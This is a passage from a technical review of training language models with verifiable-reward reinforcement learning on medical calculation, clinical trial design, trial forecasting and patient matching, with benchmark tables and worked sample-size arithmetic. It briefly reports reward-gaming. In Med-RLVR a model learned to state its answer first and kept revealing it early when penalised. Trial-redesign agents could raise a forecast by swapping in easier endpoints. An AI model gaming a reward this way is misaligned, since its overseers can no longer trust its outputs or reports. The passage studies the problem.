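The clipping limits how much the model can change in response to one group. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, making a correct rollout 1.2 times as likely raises its term from 1.73 to 2.08, and increasing its likelihood beyond that does not raise the term further. For a wrong rollout, the benefit stops once its likelihood falls to 0.8 times the original value. The algorithm then samples new rollouts from the updated model and repeats the process.

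Most implementations compute the ratio for each token, but every token in a rollout shares the same advantage. If two mistakes cancel out and the model still reaches 25.24, training reinforces both.

The penalty for drifting helps the model keep its earlier abilities, though a heavy one would stop it learning. Lin and colleagues set its weight, $\beta$, to 0.001, and Huang and colleagues set it to 0.01. The training run in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* used no such penalty.

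### EHRMind on medical calculation

Lin and colleagues trained three copies of LLaMA-3-3B, a small open model with about 3 billion weights. The first got only RLVR, on about 10,000 questions, using two graphics processors. The second got only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on about 2,000 worked examples taken from the benchmark's step-by-step explanations. The third got SFT as a warm-up, then RLVR. The table shows their percentage accuracy on 1,047 test questions.

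| Type of calculation | Starting model | RLVR alone | SFT alone | SFT, then RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values | 8.87 | 38.83 | 30.88 | 55.66 |
| Physical measurements | 15.83 | 86.25 | 49.19 | 81.25 |
| Dates | 1.67 | 35.00 | 55.00 | 53.33 |
| Dosage conversion | 7.50 | 7.50 | 75.00 | 80.00 |
| Risk scores | 7.92 | 19.58 | 26.25 | 22.08 |
| Severity scores | 8.75 | 7.50 | 16.25 | 18.75 |
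| Diagnostic criteria | 8.33 | 35.00 | 63.33 | 63.33 |
| All questions | 9.74 | 41.26 | 37.82 | 51.96 |

RLVR alone, using only questions and final answers, raised overall accuracy from 9.74% to 41.26%. Accuracy on physical measurements rose by 70 points, but dosage conversion stayed at 3 correct answers out of 40. The warm-up raised dosage conversion to 30 out of 40, and adding RLVR raised it to 32. On risk scores, the model did slightly worse with the warm-up and RLVR than with the warm-up alone.

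Lin and colleagues could have predicted much of this before training. They used Pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, with $k$ set to 12 to match the number of rollouts. On the dosage questions in the training set, the starting model's Pass@12 was only 3.4%. In about 97 of every 100 groups, all 12 answers would therefore be wrong and all 12 advantages would be zero, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

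Across the seven types of calculation, Pass@12 before training accounted for most of the variation in the gain from RLVR ($R^2=0.91$, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit). Seven data points from one model on one benchmark are weak evidence, but the arithmetic of GRPO gives a good reason to expect this pattern. If a model answers a question correctly once in 100 tries, 89% of its groups of 12 answers to that question will contain no correct answer.

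Dosage conversion is hard to learn by trial and error because it depends on facts that the small model lacked. If the model doesn't know that 20 mg of hydrocortisone is equivalent to about 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, it will rarely guess the right dose, and a reward of 0 doesn't reveal the ratio. A worked example states the ratio, so the model can learn from it to get some conversions right. RLVR needs those early successes, and can then make them more frequent. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-weight model scored 17.5% on dosage conversion with SFT alone and 87.5% with the full recipe, which added reinforcement learning as a second stage.

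For risk scores, severity scores and diagnostic criteria, which have a limited set of possible answers, Lin and colleagues used the stricter version of Pass@12 that discounts lucky guesses. With $C$ possible answers, a question passed only if the model was right in at least $\lceil k/C\rceil+2$ of $k$ attempts and its answers were not too scattered. For severity scores, which had seven possible values, that meant at least 4 right answers out of 12. This version can be too strict, since even one success in a group gives GRPO a training signal.

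The test takes much less time than training. On the trial-matching task, sampling 12 answers for each of 300 patients took about an hour, while RLVR took more than seven hours to reach its best result.

### Where medical calculation stands now

The small EHRMind model scored 51.96%, higher than every model Lin and colleagues compared it with, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer systems do much better. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a short program for each calculator, so that a fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights only had to read the patient's values from the note. This system scored 86.73% on a corrected version of the benchmark, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 running its own Python code (86.24%). The same 8-billion-weight model scored 69.46% when fine-tuned to give the final answer itself.

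Much of the benchmark's original difficulty lay in remembering formulas. When Krohn-Grimberghe put the relevant formula or scoring rule in the prompt, the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5% with no further training. GPT-5.2 solved most of the remaining questions, and Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that a model of that strength could get 95% to 97% right. Doctors don't memorize these formulas, so a benchmark that withholds them tests a skill with little clinical use.

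Running code helps a model less when it lacks the formula and the patient's values. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model write a program for each question. It scored 44.71% when it had to recall the formula and find the values in the note, and 90.53% when the prompt supplied both. With both supplied but no code, it scored 83.47%.

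These results weaken the case for using RLVR to teach a model formulas. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues also had concerns about 16 of the benchmark's 55 formulas, including four that newer guidelines have replaced. A hospital can correct a formula in a program by editing a line, but a model that has learned the old one may need retraining.

Reading the note is a more promising target for training. Zhong and colleagues' system got 146 questions wrong, and in 80 of them it had extracted a value incorrectly. In one case, the note said the patient was taking atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol, but the model failed to count high cholesterol as a risk factor. The team suggests using reinforcement learning to reward correct extraction as well as the correct final answer. This would need realistic notes. The training cases in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* are easy to produce in large numbers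 because a program draws random values and calculates the answer, but the program lists the values plainly, so the model gets little practice at finding them.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Krohn-Grimberghe lists 73.95% as the best published result for RLVR on MedCalc-Bench. In Wang and colleagues' table, DeepSeek-R1 got that score without any training on medical calculation, and their own trained model scored 51.34%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 48.13% in Lin and colleagues' table, so the prompts, the scoring or the version of the questions must have differed a lot.

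### Exam questions, and a fair comparison with SFT

Med-RLVR was an early test of whether RLVR works on medical exam questions. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a pretrained model with 3 billion weights, on about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA. They used PPO, which is older than GRPO and has the same kind of clipping. Instead of comparing the rollouts in a group, PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward.

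On new MedQA questions, the RLVR model did about as well as a model trained with SFT on the same training questions. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, it scored about 8 percentage points higher. This suggests that RLVR taught it something that transfers to unfamiliar questions. However, the SFT model had learned to answer with only a letter, so the difference may come partly from letting the RLVR model reason before answering.

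The model's reasoning was less impressive than DeepSeek's: it was short and showed no signs of self-checking. Partway through training, the model began opening its reasoning with statements such as "The correct answer is C" and justifying the choice afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues penalised this, the model started revealing the answer early in other ways. They suspect that having the options in the prompt makes this shortcut possible.

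Huang and colleagues ran a comparison in which the SFT model did learn to reason. They trained it on written exam questions with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. On six sets of medical image questions, SFT lowered the average accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter MedVLThinker model from 53.50% to 43.83%, while RLVR on the same exam questions raised it to 54.88%. RLVR also improved a 32-billion-parameter model from 60.20% to 63.12%.

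This is only weak evidence for RLVR. The gains were small, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that long explanations from a text-only model may be poor examples for a model that has to interpret scans. In EHRMind, where the worked examples closely matched the task, SFT alone nearly equalled RLVR alone. SFT outperformed RLVR in one study whose reward came from a medical ontology (a structured vocabulary of medical terms).

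### Does RLVR add ability or make it more reliable?

Accuracy can rise because the model now solves questions that were beyond it, or because it more consistently solves questions it used to get right only sometimes. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a new ability only if the trained model can solve a problem that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. It classifies solving a problem more often as an improvement in efficiency.

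Because sampling is finite, researchers compare Pass@k at a large $k$, often 256. If RLVR only makes existing ability more reliable, the trained model should outperform the base model with one attempt per question, but this advantage should disappear as the number of attempts increases. An influential 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found roughly this. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the study found that standard RLVR often improved first-attempt accuracy without extending the range of problems the model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed that range.

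This result is unsurprising given how GRPO works. Training can only strengthen rollouts that the model already produces, and a question with no correct rollout contributes nothing. As successful rollouts become more likely, the alternatives become less likely. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reviews evidence that such updates can raise accuracy while making responses less varied. The trained model may then no longer solve some questions that the starting model solved once in a hundred tries. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a better average on the first attempt can hide these losses, so developers should count the questions that the starting model could solve and the trained model cannot.

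*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly reports that RLVR improved arithmetic by shifting which outputs the model tends to produce, without changing how it internally represents its reasoning errors.

But there is also direct evidence that RLVR can extend what a model can do. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked mathematics problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable fraction became solvable during training, including on a test that the training data did not cover. As training continued, the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems, so its Pass@256 could stay flat or fall even while it was learning to solve new ones.

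A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so zero successes doesn't prove that the model can't solve it. Some problems that seem newly solvable after training may have been solvable before, though the difference between a rare success and none hardly matters to someone who can make only a few attempts.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in the starting model, the task and the length of training. The medical evidence comes mostly from small models and short training runs.

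In EHRMind, 15 of the 69 kinds of test question needed a formula or concept missing from the training data. The fully trained model improved a lot on the kinds it had seen, often matching or beating o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. It did much worse on unseen risk and severity scores, where o3-mini kept a clear lead. Lin and colleagues conclude that RLVR helps a model use knowledge it already has but doesn't add new knowledge. Their test can't settle the wider dispute, because it scored only one answer to each unfamiliar question and didn't check whether the starting model could have succeeded given many attempts.

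Huang and colleagues also interpret their gains as greater reliability. Before training, the model attempted each question 16 times and got many right only some of the time. They suggest that RLVR made it more likely to get these right on the first try. This is plausible, but they did not report repeating the 16 attempts after training. They had also removed the questions that the smallest model never solved, so their experiment was unlikely to reveal any new ability from RLVR.

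Greater reliability is valuable in itself for most clinical uses, since a doctor who asks for a creatinine clearance wants one correct answer. The dispute matters more when the starting model almost never succeeds, because the team must then decide whether more RLVR could help.

### Choosing between SFT, RLVR and both

The evidence supports a few working rules, although most of it comes from small models:

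1. Try a strong current model first, with the formula, guideline or calculator available to it. If this solves the task, training may be unnecessary.
2. Otherwise, sample 8 to 16 answers to a few hundred training questions and calculate Pass@k for each type of question separately. An overall average would have hidden EHRMind's trouble with dosage conversion. If there are only a few possible answers, require more than one success.
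3. Where the model almost never succeeds, start with SFT on worked examples that contain the missing knowledge, then measure Pass@k again. About 2,000 examples were enough for EHRMind.
4. Where the model succeeds some of the time, try RLVR alone. Add a warm-up if good worked examples exist for the same task, and be wary of examples written for a different one.
5. Where the model nearly always succeeds, leave those questions out.
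6. Keep the SFT model and compare it with the final one on every type of question. If RLVR has made one type worse, as it did with EHRMind's risk scores, the team may prefer the earlier model for that type.

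## Trial design: arms, criteria, endpoints, sample size and completion

In trial design, only the sample size can be calculated with a formula once someone has found the right inputs, as in medical calculation. No formula determines which patients a trial should admit or which endpoint it should use. For those choices, the closest thing to an answer key is the public record of what earlier investigators chose.

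TrialPanorama is a large database of clinical trial records, with questions built from it and two models trained on those questions. *Panacea* (2024), which describes an earlier model for clinical trials, used the same name for a different benchmark that also has eight tasks.

### From trial records to questions

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gathered about 1.6 million records from 15 sources for *Benchmarking and developing large language models using one million clinical trials*. Just over half come from trial registries and the rest from papers in PubMed. The team used these records to make 152,000 training and test questions for eight tasks, three in systematic reviews and five in trial design. An earlier version of the paper, *TRIALPANORAMA* (2025), reports that seven people compared about 1,500 records with the original sources and found more than 90% of the entries valid in most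 parts of the database.

Three of the design tasks are multiple choice. The model reads a trial's title and a short summary, then picks which of four descriptions gives the trial's real arms, eligibility criteria or primary endpoints. The wrong options come from other trials cited in the same Cochrane systematic review, so they usually concern a related disease. If the review cites too few trials, the remaining options come from random trials. Each task has about 27,000 training questions, and the 1,000 newest trials form the test set.

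Some of the published examples are easier than this suggests. In one, the model must pick the arms of the Submacular Surgery Trials, which compared an eye operation with observation. Only one option describes an operation, and the other three describe drugs. In another, the model must pick the eligibility criteria for a trial in scleroderma, a disease that can scar the lungs. Only one option mentions scleroderma. The other three describe patients with a different lung disease, and two of them are identical. A model can answer both questions by matching words, without reasoning about how the trial should be designed.

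The endpoint example, about children with a lazy eye, is harder. All four options measure how well the child sees, mostly at different times. The correct answer is six months, but nothing in the summary indicates this, and another team could reasonably have chosen a different time.

For sample size, the team found 2,143 trials whose published protocol had a paragraph stating the same enrollment as the registry. A language model summarized the assumptions in that paragraph, such as the expected effect and the dropout rate. The model under test receives this summary and a description of the trial, and outputs a sample size, which counts as correct if it is within 20% of the registered enrollment. The team set aside 1,000 trials for testing, which left only 1,143 for training and validation.

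In the completion task, the model reads the trial's phase, arms, criteria and other features, and predicts whether the trial finished or stopped early. If it stopped early, the model also picks one of five reasons, such as poor enrollment or safety. The registry records whether each trial finished, but the reasons are less reliable labels because software sorted the sponsors' explanations into the five categories.

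### Early scores and the trained models

*TRIALPANORAMA* tested five general models, all from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date. Accuracy ranged from 78.4% to 85.9% on arms, from 55.0% to 80.4% on criteria and from 52.1% to 69.1% on endpoints. This order fits the published examples, since a trial's title often includes the treatment but rarely the time at which investigators will measure its effect. On sample size, the best model (OpenAI's o3-mini) got 25.2% of its answers within 20% of the label, and the worst got 3.3%. Balanced accuracy on completion ranged from 51.0% to 59.3%, where chance is 50%.

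Wang and colleagues then trained two open models with 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. They first used SFT on every task, starting with those that had tens of thousands of examples and then moving to the smaller ones, so that the large tasks would not dominate. After SFT, they used RLVR on only two tasks, estimating sample size and writing search queries for systematic reviews. For sample size, the reward depended on how far the model's number was from the registered one. Correct formatting added 0.1 to the reward, and bad formatting subtracted 2. GRPO compared eight rollouts for each question.

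The table shows the trained Qwen model's scores on the design tasks. The scores for the general models come from the 2025 version of the paper. All figures are percentages except sample size, which is measured as the average error in the number of patients, so lower is better.

| Task | Llama-70B | Best general model | Trained Qwen3-8B | Improvement on Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | 84.6 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 5.2% |
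| Eligibility criteria | 72.6 | 80.4 | 87.1 | 20.0% |
| Endpoints | 61.8 | 69.1 | 78.2 | 26.5% |
| Sample size (average error) | 633.3 | 411.4 | 393.6 | 37.8% |
| Completed or stopped | 52.6 | 59.3 | 72.8 | 38.4% |
| Reason for stopping | 17.9 | 19.5 | 31.1 | 73.7% |

The 2026 abstract lists nine improvements for eight tasks because, as the last column shows, it counts completion twice, once for the verdict and once for the reason. The column gives relative improvements, which make some results look better than they are. The 73.7% improvement is a rise from 17.9% to 31.1%, on a question where guessing evenly among the five reasons would score 20%. In the 2026 paper, o3-mini scored 89.0% on arms and 84.4% on criteria, higher than in the first version, so the trained Qwen model only matched it on arms.

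These results are good evidence that a small model can learn a lot from trial records. They provide much less evidence about RLVR, because SFT alone produced the gains on arms, criteria, endpoints and completion. Sample size is the only design task that used RLVR. Wang and colleagues report that SFT was not enough for good performance on that task, but they mainly compare the finished model with untrained ones, which doesn't separate the effects of RLVR and SFT.

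The average error is also a poor measure of accuracy on a typical trial, because large trials dominate it. An answer that is off by 10% on a trial of 10,000 patients adds 1,000 to the total error, while an answer of 120 for a trial of 60 adds only 60. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4o-mini had a smaller average error than o3-mini (411.4 against 452.1) but got fewer answers within 20% of the true size (22.8% against 25.2%). The dominance of large trials matters less during training, because GRPO scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question, so a reward based on distance need not favor large trials.

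### Working out a sample size

Suppose investigators expect 30% of patients in the control arm to have a heart attack, and 20% of those who get the new drug. They want an 80% chance of detecting this difference at a two-sided significance level of 5%. A standard formula for the number of patients per arm is

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

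Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two expected rates. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution and are 1.960 for the significance level and 0.842 for the power. The square of their sum is about 7.849, so

$$n=\frac{7.849\times(0.21+0.16)}{0.10^2}\approx 290.4$$

The investigators round up to 291 per arm, or 582 in all.

Other textbook methods give slightly different answers. One that pools the two rates gives a total of 588, and adding a common correction for small samples raises that to 626. A 20% margin around 582 runs from 466 to 698, so all three answers pass, as they should, because a statistician could defend any of them.

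If the investigators expect a rate of 22% with the drug instead of 20%, the formula gives 468 patients per arm, or 936 in all, which is far outside the margin. Even a rate of 21% would bring the total to 730, which also fails. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so a slightly smaller difference takes many more patients to detect.

A computer can check the arithmetic in a sample size calculation, but whether to expect 20% or 22% is a judgement. Investigators may rely on an earlier trial that was small and perhaps lucky, ask what improvement would be worth having, or work backwards from the number of patients they can afford. The trial's result doesn't show whether their expectation was reasonable, because a reasonable expectation can turn out wrong.

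TrialPanorama avoids this difficulty by putting the assumptions in the prompt. This makes the label much fairer, but the model no longer has to choose the assumptions, which is the hardest decision. The remaining task is mostly reading and arithmetic, and a short program can do the arithmetic.

Before training on these questions, a team could run the formula on the stated assumptions and count how often the result is within 20% of the label. If that happened for only 60% of simple two-arm trials, many of the other labels would probably depend on something missing from the prompt, such as the budget, and RLVR on those questions would reward lucky guesses.

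Some trials have no such formula. Phase I cancer trials mainly look for a dose that patients can tolerate, and statisticians choose among several methods for raising the dose from one group of patients to the next. *TrialDesignBench* (2026) asks models to recommend a method for 617 early-phase cancer trials, given three levels of detail about each trial. The label is the method selected by one expert workflow written out as rules. Every model tested fell short of this workflow. The rules make the answer checkable, but *TrialDesignBench* acknowledges that other experts could choose differently.

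### What registry labels teach

Wang and colleagues say that the labels in their benchmark reflect historical practice, not necessarily the best designs. They add that registry data may lag behind newer kinds of trial, such as adaptive trials, whose design can change as results come in.

Sponsors often make eligibility criteria too narrow, and *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) notes that the resulting shortage of patients can keep a trial from finishing. If most past anticoagulant trials had excluded people over 80, a model trained on records of those trials would learn to exclude that age group too and would score well for doing so, even though their risk of stroke is among the highest.

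Sponsors sometimes correct criteria themselves. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) used protocol amendments from 5,735 trials to build 11,913 examples, each with the original criteria, evidence for a change and the revised version. A model trained on a database that holds only the original version will learn criteria that the sponsor has since abandoned. The revision is probably a better label because it comes with a reason. But it is still one sponsor's decision, and a sponsor may relax a criterion simply because recruitment is slow.

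Endpoints have a similar problem. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for something patients care about, as bone density does for fractures. In the TrialPanorama database, blood pressure is by far the most common biomarker of this type, with over 60,000 mentions, though not all of them are as endpoints. Bone density is also frequent. Blood pressure predicts the risk of stroke fairly well, but a drug can increase bone density without preventing many fractures. A sponsor may still choose density because the trial will then take one year instead of five, and the label will be the same as if the choice had been made on medical grounds.

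Keeping only the designs of successful trials would remove about half the data. *DeepImagine* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 50.45% of 14,451 recent phase II and III drug trials with posted results missed their primary objectives. Filtering by success could also make the labels worse, because a well-designed trial of an ineffective drug should fail and a trial with an easy endpoint is more likely to succeed.

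Training models on past trials may also affect which drugs companies develop. *AI Models for Predicting Clinical Trial Success* warns that such models could favor "me-too" drugs in familiar areas, and that trial registries overrepresent Western countries and successful outcomes.

The best reply is that past designs contain much expertise. Biostatisticians calculated the sample sizes, and ethics committees reviewed the protocols. A criterion that looks fussy may exist because a patient died in an earlier trial. A model that knows the conventions could help an inexperienced designer, for instance by pointing out that almost every similar trial excluded people with kidney failure.

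This is a convincing reason to use the records and to re-examine any design that departs from them. But agreement with the record is not a good measure of design quality, because the verifier rewards an unquestioned habit as much as a lesson learned from hard experience. Wang and colleagues had the trained Qwen model write some designs in its own words, and six did not align with the registered version. Most of the six were still clinically plausible, and only one differed in an important way. The sample was small and meant as an illustration, but it suggests that a strict verifier would fail some good designs.

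### Forecasting whether a trial will finish and what it will find

A label that comes from a later event, such as trial completion, avoids some of this trouble because the sponsor cannot simply choose it. The trained models scored 72.8% and 74.3% on predicting completion, which shows that a trial's registered features contain information about whether it will finish.

The way the test set was built may help the models, though. It contains the newest trials, and a trial has a label only if it has already finished or stopped early. A five-year trial that began two years ago can therefore appear only if it stopped early, while a six-month trial could have finished or stopped. A model could gain some accuracy by learning that long trials in the data tend to have stopped early. Even a forecast that did not rely on this pattern would not show a designer what to change in the trial.

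Forecasting a trial's results is a related task with a clearer question. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) poses questions such as whether the treatment arm will do significantly better than the comparison arm on a given endpoint. The label is the result the investigators later report. The platform scores a forecast only if no result was public before a cutoff date. This is hard to establish, because results can appear in a press release or at a conference years before they reach a registry. A researcher searched by hand for early results from 50 trials that had passed the automatic check and found them for only one, in a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

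On the questions with a cutoff of August 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both predicted whether the treatment would beat the comparison with a balanced accuracy of about 74%, while a small neural network trained on past trials scored 67.6%. But the small network was better at predicting whether a trial would meet its endpoint, scoring 67.8% against about 58% for the two large models. Past results evidently contain patterns that the large models were not using, which is a reason to try training large models on those results.

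In such training, the model may already know the answers. Opus 4.5 scored 80.2% on the endpoint questions with a January 2025 cutoff and 57.9% on the August set. Some of the results in the January set may have been in its training data, and *CT Open* interprets the drop as a sign that remembered results can inflate scores. But GPT-5, which the paper did not flag as contaminated, fell almost as far, from 77.6% to 58.2%, so much of the drop probably came from differences between the two sets of questions.

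This concern remains serious for RLVR. *CT Open* offers about 15,000 training questions, but only 8.8% of the trials behind them began in 2020 or later. A model may have read many of the results during pretraining, and rewarding correct answers would then strengthen its recall as much as its forecasting. Trials that reported after the model's training data ends would be safer, but they are far fewer.

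OpenAI and the biotech company Babylon Biosciences have used reinforcement learning to predict clinical trial success. According to Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes*, they trained o3-mini on scientific literature and findings from 430 trials, and Babylon's staff designed a grader to score each answer. The label was essentially whether the drug had succeeded. On a blinded set of studies, the model's AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.84. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would score 0.5.

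This is a large gain from few trials, though it would mean less if o3-mini's pretraining data included any of the blinded results. The companies did not break the score down by stage of development. Babylon's chief executive, Sacha Schermerhorn, said that a model initially predicts success too often because researchers publish successes more readily than failures, and that the training reduced this tendency. Fierce Biotech notes that past trials' eligibility criteria excluded many women. Schermerhorn thinks such biases will be very hard to offset until more trials enroll diverse patients.

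Zheng and colleagues trained a system that starts from a similar past trial with a known result and changes one feature at a time, such as the drug or the eligibility criteria, predicting the new result after each change. Some steps have real training labels, because a single trial reports results for several arms and endpoints. GPT-5 generated the labels for the other steps, so those labels include any errors it made. For the steps with real labels, they used supervised fine-tuning with explanations that GPT-5 wrote after seeing the results.

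A company also has to decide which trials to run. *Offline Policy Learning for Clinical-Trial Strategy*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, trained models on 881 past decision points in 45 cancer drug programmes. The label is the set of trials that the company ran over the next six months. Some of the models imitated past decisions, and others gave more weight to decisions with a higher reward. The models were scored with F1, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true answers that the model finds. On decisions made after August 2025, the trained models reached an F1 score of 39.9% for naming the diseases the company would study, compared with 11.2% for the best general agent with search tools. Predicting what a company will do is useful to a competitor, but the F1 score does not measure whether the company chose well.

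### Drafting and redesigning protocols

A full protocol is harder to check than any one of its parts. *POET* (Das, Kero and colleagues, 2026) covers only the eligibility criteria, and lets a clinician steer a draft by choosing themes such as laboratory results or behavior. Guided drafts did better than unguided ones on automatic measures, written rubrics and clinicians' ratings, but those ratings are assessments of quality and cannot be checked against a stored answer.

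*Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write whole protocols for laboratory experiments. The reward measures how closely the protocol's structure, the order of its steps and the actions in them match a reference. This suits laboratory work, where adding chemicals in the wrong order can ruin an experiment. A similar reward could check that a trial protocol puts consent before randomization, but it would not show whether stroke within three years was a sensible endpoint.

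*ClinicalReTrial* (2026) uses a forecast in place of a label for that kind of decision. AI agents take a failed trial and propose changes to its criteria, dose or endpoints. A separate model then estimates each new version's chance of success, and this estimate guides the next round of changes. If the model gives the original trial a 35% chance and a revised one 55%, the agents will treat the revision as an improvement, although nobody has run the revised trial.

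The forecasting model's 55% estimate may even be correct. Zheng and colleagues point out that phase I trials succeed more often than phase III trials because their endpoints are typically easier to meet. Agents could therefore raise the estimate by replacing the endpoint of stroke within three years with a blood test showing that the drug slows clotting. An anticoagulant would almost certainly pass, but the trial would no longer show whether it prevents strokes.

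## Matching patients to eligibility criteria

Staff must find patients who meet a trial's criteria, usually by reading records one at a time. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, attribute 36.7% of early stops in randomized trials to poor recruitment. A model can help by assessing whether a patient meets each criterion, such as having atrial fibrillation, or by giving a single answer on whether the patient can join the trial.

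### From criterion verdicts to a trial verdict

A verdict on an eligibility criterion needs more than a yes or a no. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses four labels: met, not met, insufficient information, and not applicable. For an exclusion criterion, "met" means the patient has the disqualifying condition.

Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Discovery*, give a rule for combining the criterion verdicts:

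$$\text{trial verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{ineligible} & \text{if any exclusion criterion is met}\\ \text{irrelevant} & \text{otherwise, if any inclusion criterion is not met}\\ \text{eligible} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The invented anticoagulant trial only takes people aged 65 or over, so no 50-year-old can join. Even so, a 50-year-old with a recent major bleed is classed as ineligible, while one without is classed as irrelevant. The rule requires a yes-or-no answer for every criterion, so it does not cover cases where information is missing.

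Small errors add up under this rule. Suppose a trial has 20 criteria and a model judges each one with 95% accuracy, with independent errors. The chance that it gets all 20 right is

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

This system would look very safe because it would rarely accept an ineligible patient, but it would turn away most of the eligible patients the trial needs. The model accepts an eligible patient only if all 20 verdicts are right, so it rejects 64% of eligible patients. It accepts a patient who fails exactly one criterion only if it misses that failure and gets the other 19 right, which happens about 2% of the time.

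An accuracy of 95% is realistic. In *TrialMatchAI* (2025), experts checked 950 criterion verdicts on synthetic patients and found accuracies from 88.8% to 98.2%, depending on the type of verdict. Assuming that errors are independent is less realistic, because one confusing note can cause several errors for one patient and none for others. Ghosh and colleagues cite a model that was tested on six stroke trials and had an F1 score of 0.91 on criteria and 0.81 on whole trials. That drop is much smaller than the calculation suggests.

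### Which verdict to reward

A reward based on the trial verdict is easier to set up than one based on criterion verdicts, because more labels exist. The 2021 clinical trials track of TREC, a series of competitions for search systems, has 35,832 trial verdicts, while a public dataset made to test a matching system called TrialGPT has 1,015 criterion verdicts. The trial verdict is also closer to what a recruiting hospital wants to know.

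But the eligibility verdict shows little about how the model reached it. Suppose a man of 70 cannot join the anticoagulant trial because he had a major bleed in March. A model that overlooks the bleed but misreads his kidney result as too low will still answer "ineligible" and receive full reward despite both mistakes. When a trial has 20 criteria, a model can reach "ineligible" through many different errors.

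Rewarding each criterion verdict would penalise both mistakes. It would also give partial credit, so GRPO could reinforce a rollout with 18 correct verdicts more than one with 12, even if both reached the wrong conclusion about the trial. The main drawback is that someone has to label every criterion. Common verdicts can also dominate the reward. Of the 774 TrialGPT examples that He and colleagues used for testing, 366 were labelled "not met", so a model that always gave that answer would be right 47% of the time. Giving each of the four labels equal weight would reduce its score to 25%.

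A team that has labels for individual criteria should generally base the reward on those labels and use a short program to combine the model's criterion verdicts into an overall eligibility decision. It can then test the whole system against the trial-level verdicts and count the eligible patients it misses.

### EHRMind on TREC 2021

Lin and colleagues applied their EHRMind recipe to the TREC data and based the reward on the model's verdict, which classified each pair of patient and trial as excluded, irrelevant or eligible. The 75 patients are synthetic, each described in five to ten sentences that resemble a hospital admission note. The trials are real and come from ClinicalTrials.gov.

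They trained the same 3-billion-weight model on 11,258 pairs and tested it on 10,068. For the warm-up, GPT-4o wrote 2,998 worked examples after seeing the reference verdicts, so it may have written plausible justifications for any that were wrong. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 33.3%, and the F1 score for each class, all as percentages.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | F1, excluded | F1, irrelevant | F1, eligible |
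|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.43 | 41.59 | 29.29 | 4.12 |
| RLVR alone | 55.38 | 71.39 | 0.53 | 63.78 |
| SFT alone | 41.71 | 44.29 | 37.55 | 58.78 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 63.14 | 71.44 | 34.61 | 71.82 |

RLVR alone doubled the balanced accuracy, but the trained model almost never identified an irrelevant trial. Since that class added almost nothing to the average, the model must have correctly classified about 83% of the pairs in the other two classes.

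Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the starting model. They tested it on 100 training examples per class using the stricter version of Pass@12, which required at least six correct answers out of 12. The model passed 42% of the excluded examples, 3% of the irrelevant ones and none of the eligible ones. RLVR therefore had few correct rollouts to reinforce on irrelevant trials.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the eligible class also started at zero and still reached an F1 score of 63.78%. A model can fail the six-out-of-twelve test and still be right once or twice, and GRPO gives a lone success among 12 rollouts a large advantage of +3.32. Early successes on eligible patients may have been enough for the model to start learning that class. Meanwhile, as training made "excluded" and "eligible" more likely answers, "irrelevant" would have become rarer. If the model gives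 that answer on only 2% of attempts, 78% of the groups for irrelevant trials contain no correct rollout, and performance on that class has little chance of recovering.

The warm-up kept the third answer, "irrelevant", in use, but the F1 score for irrelevant trials fell from 37.55% to 34.61% during the later round of RLVR. All of the gain from that round came from the other two classes.

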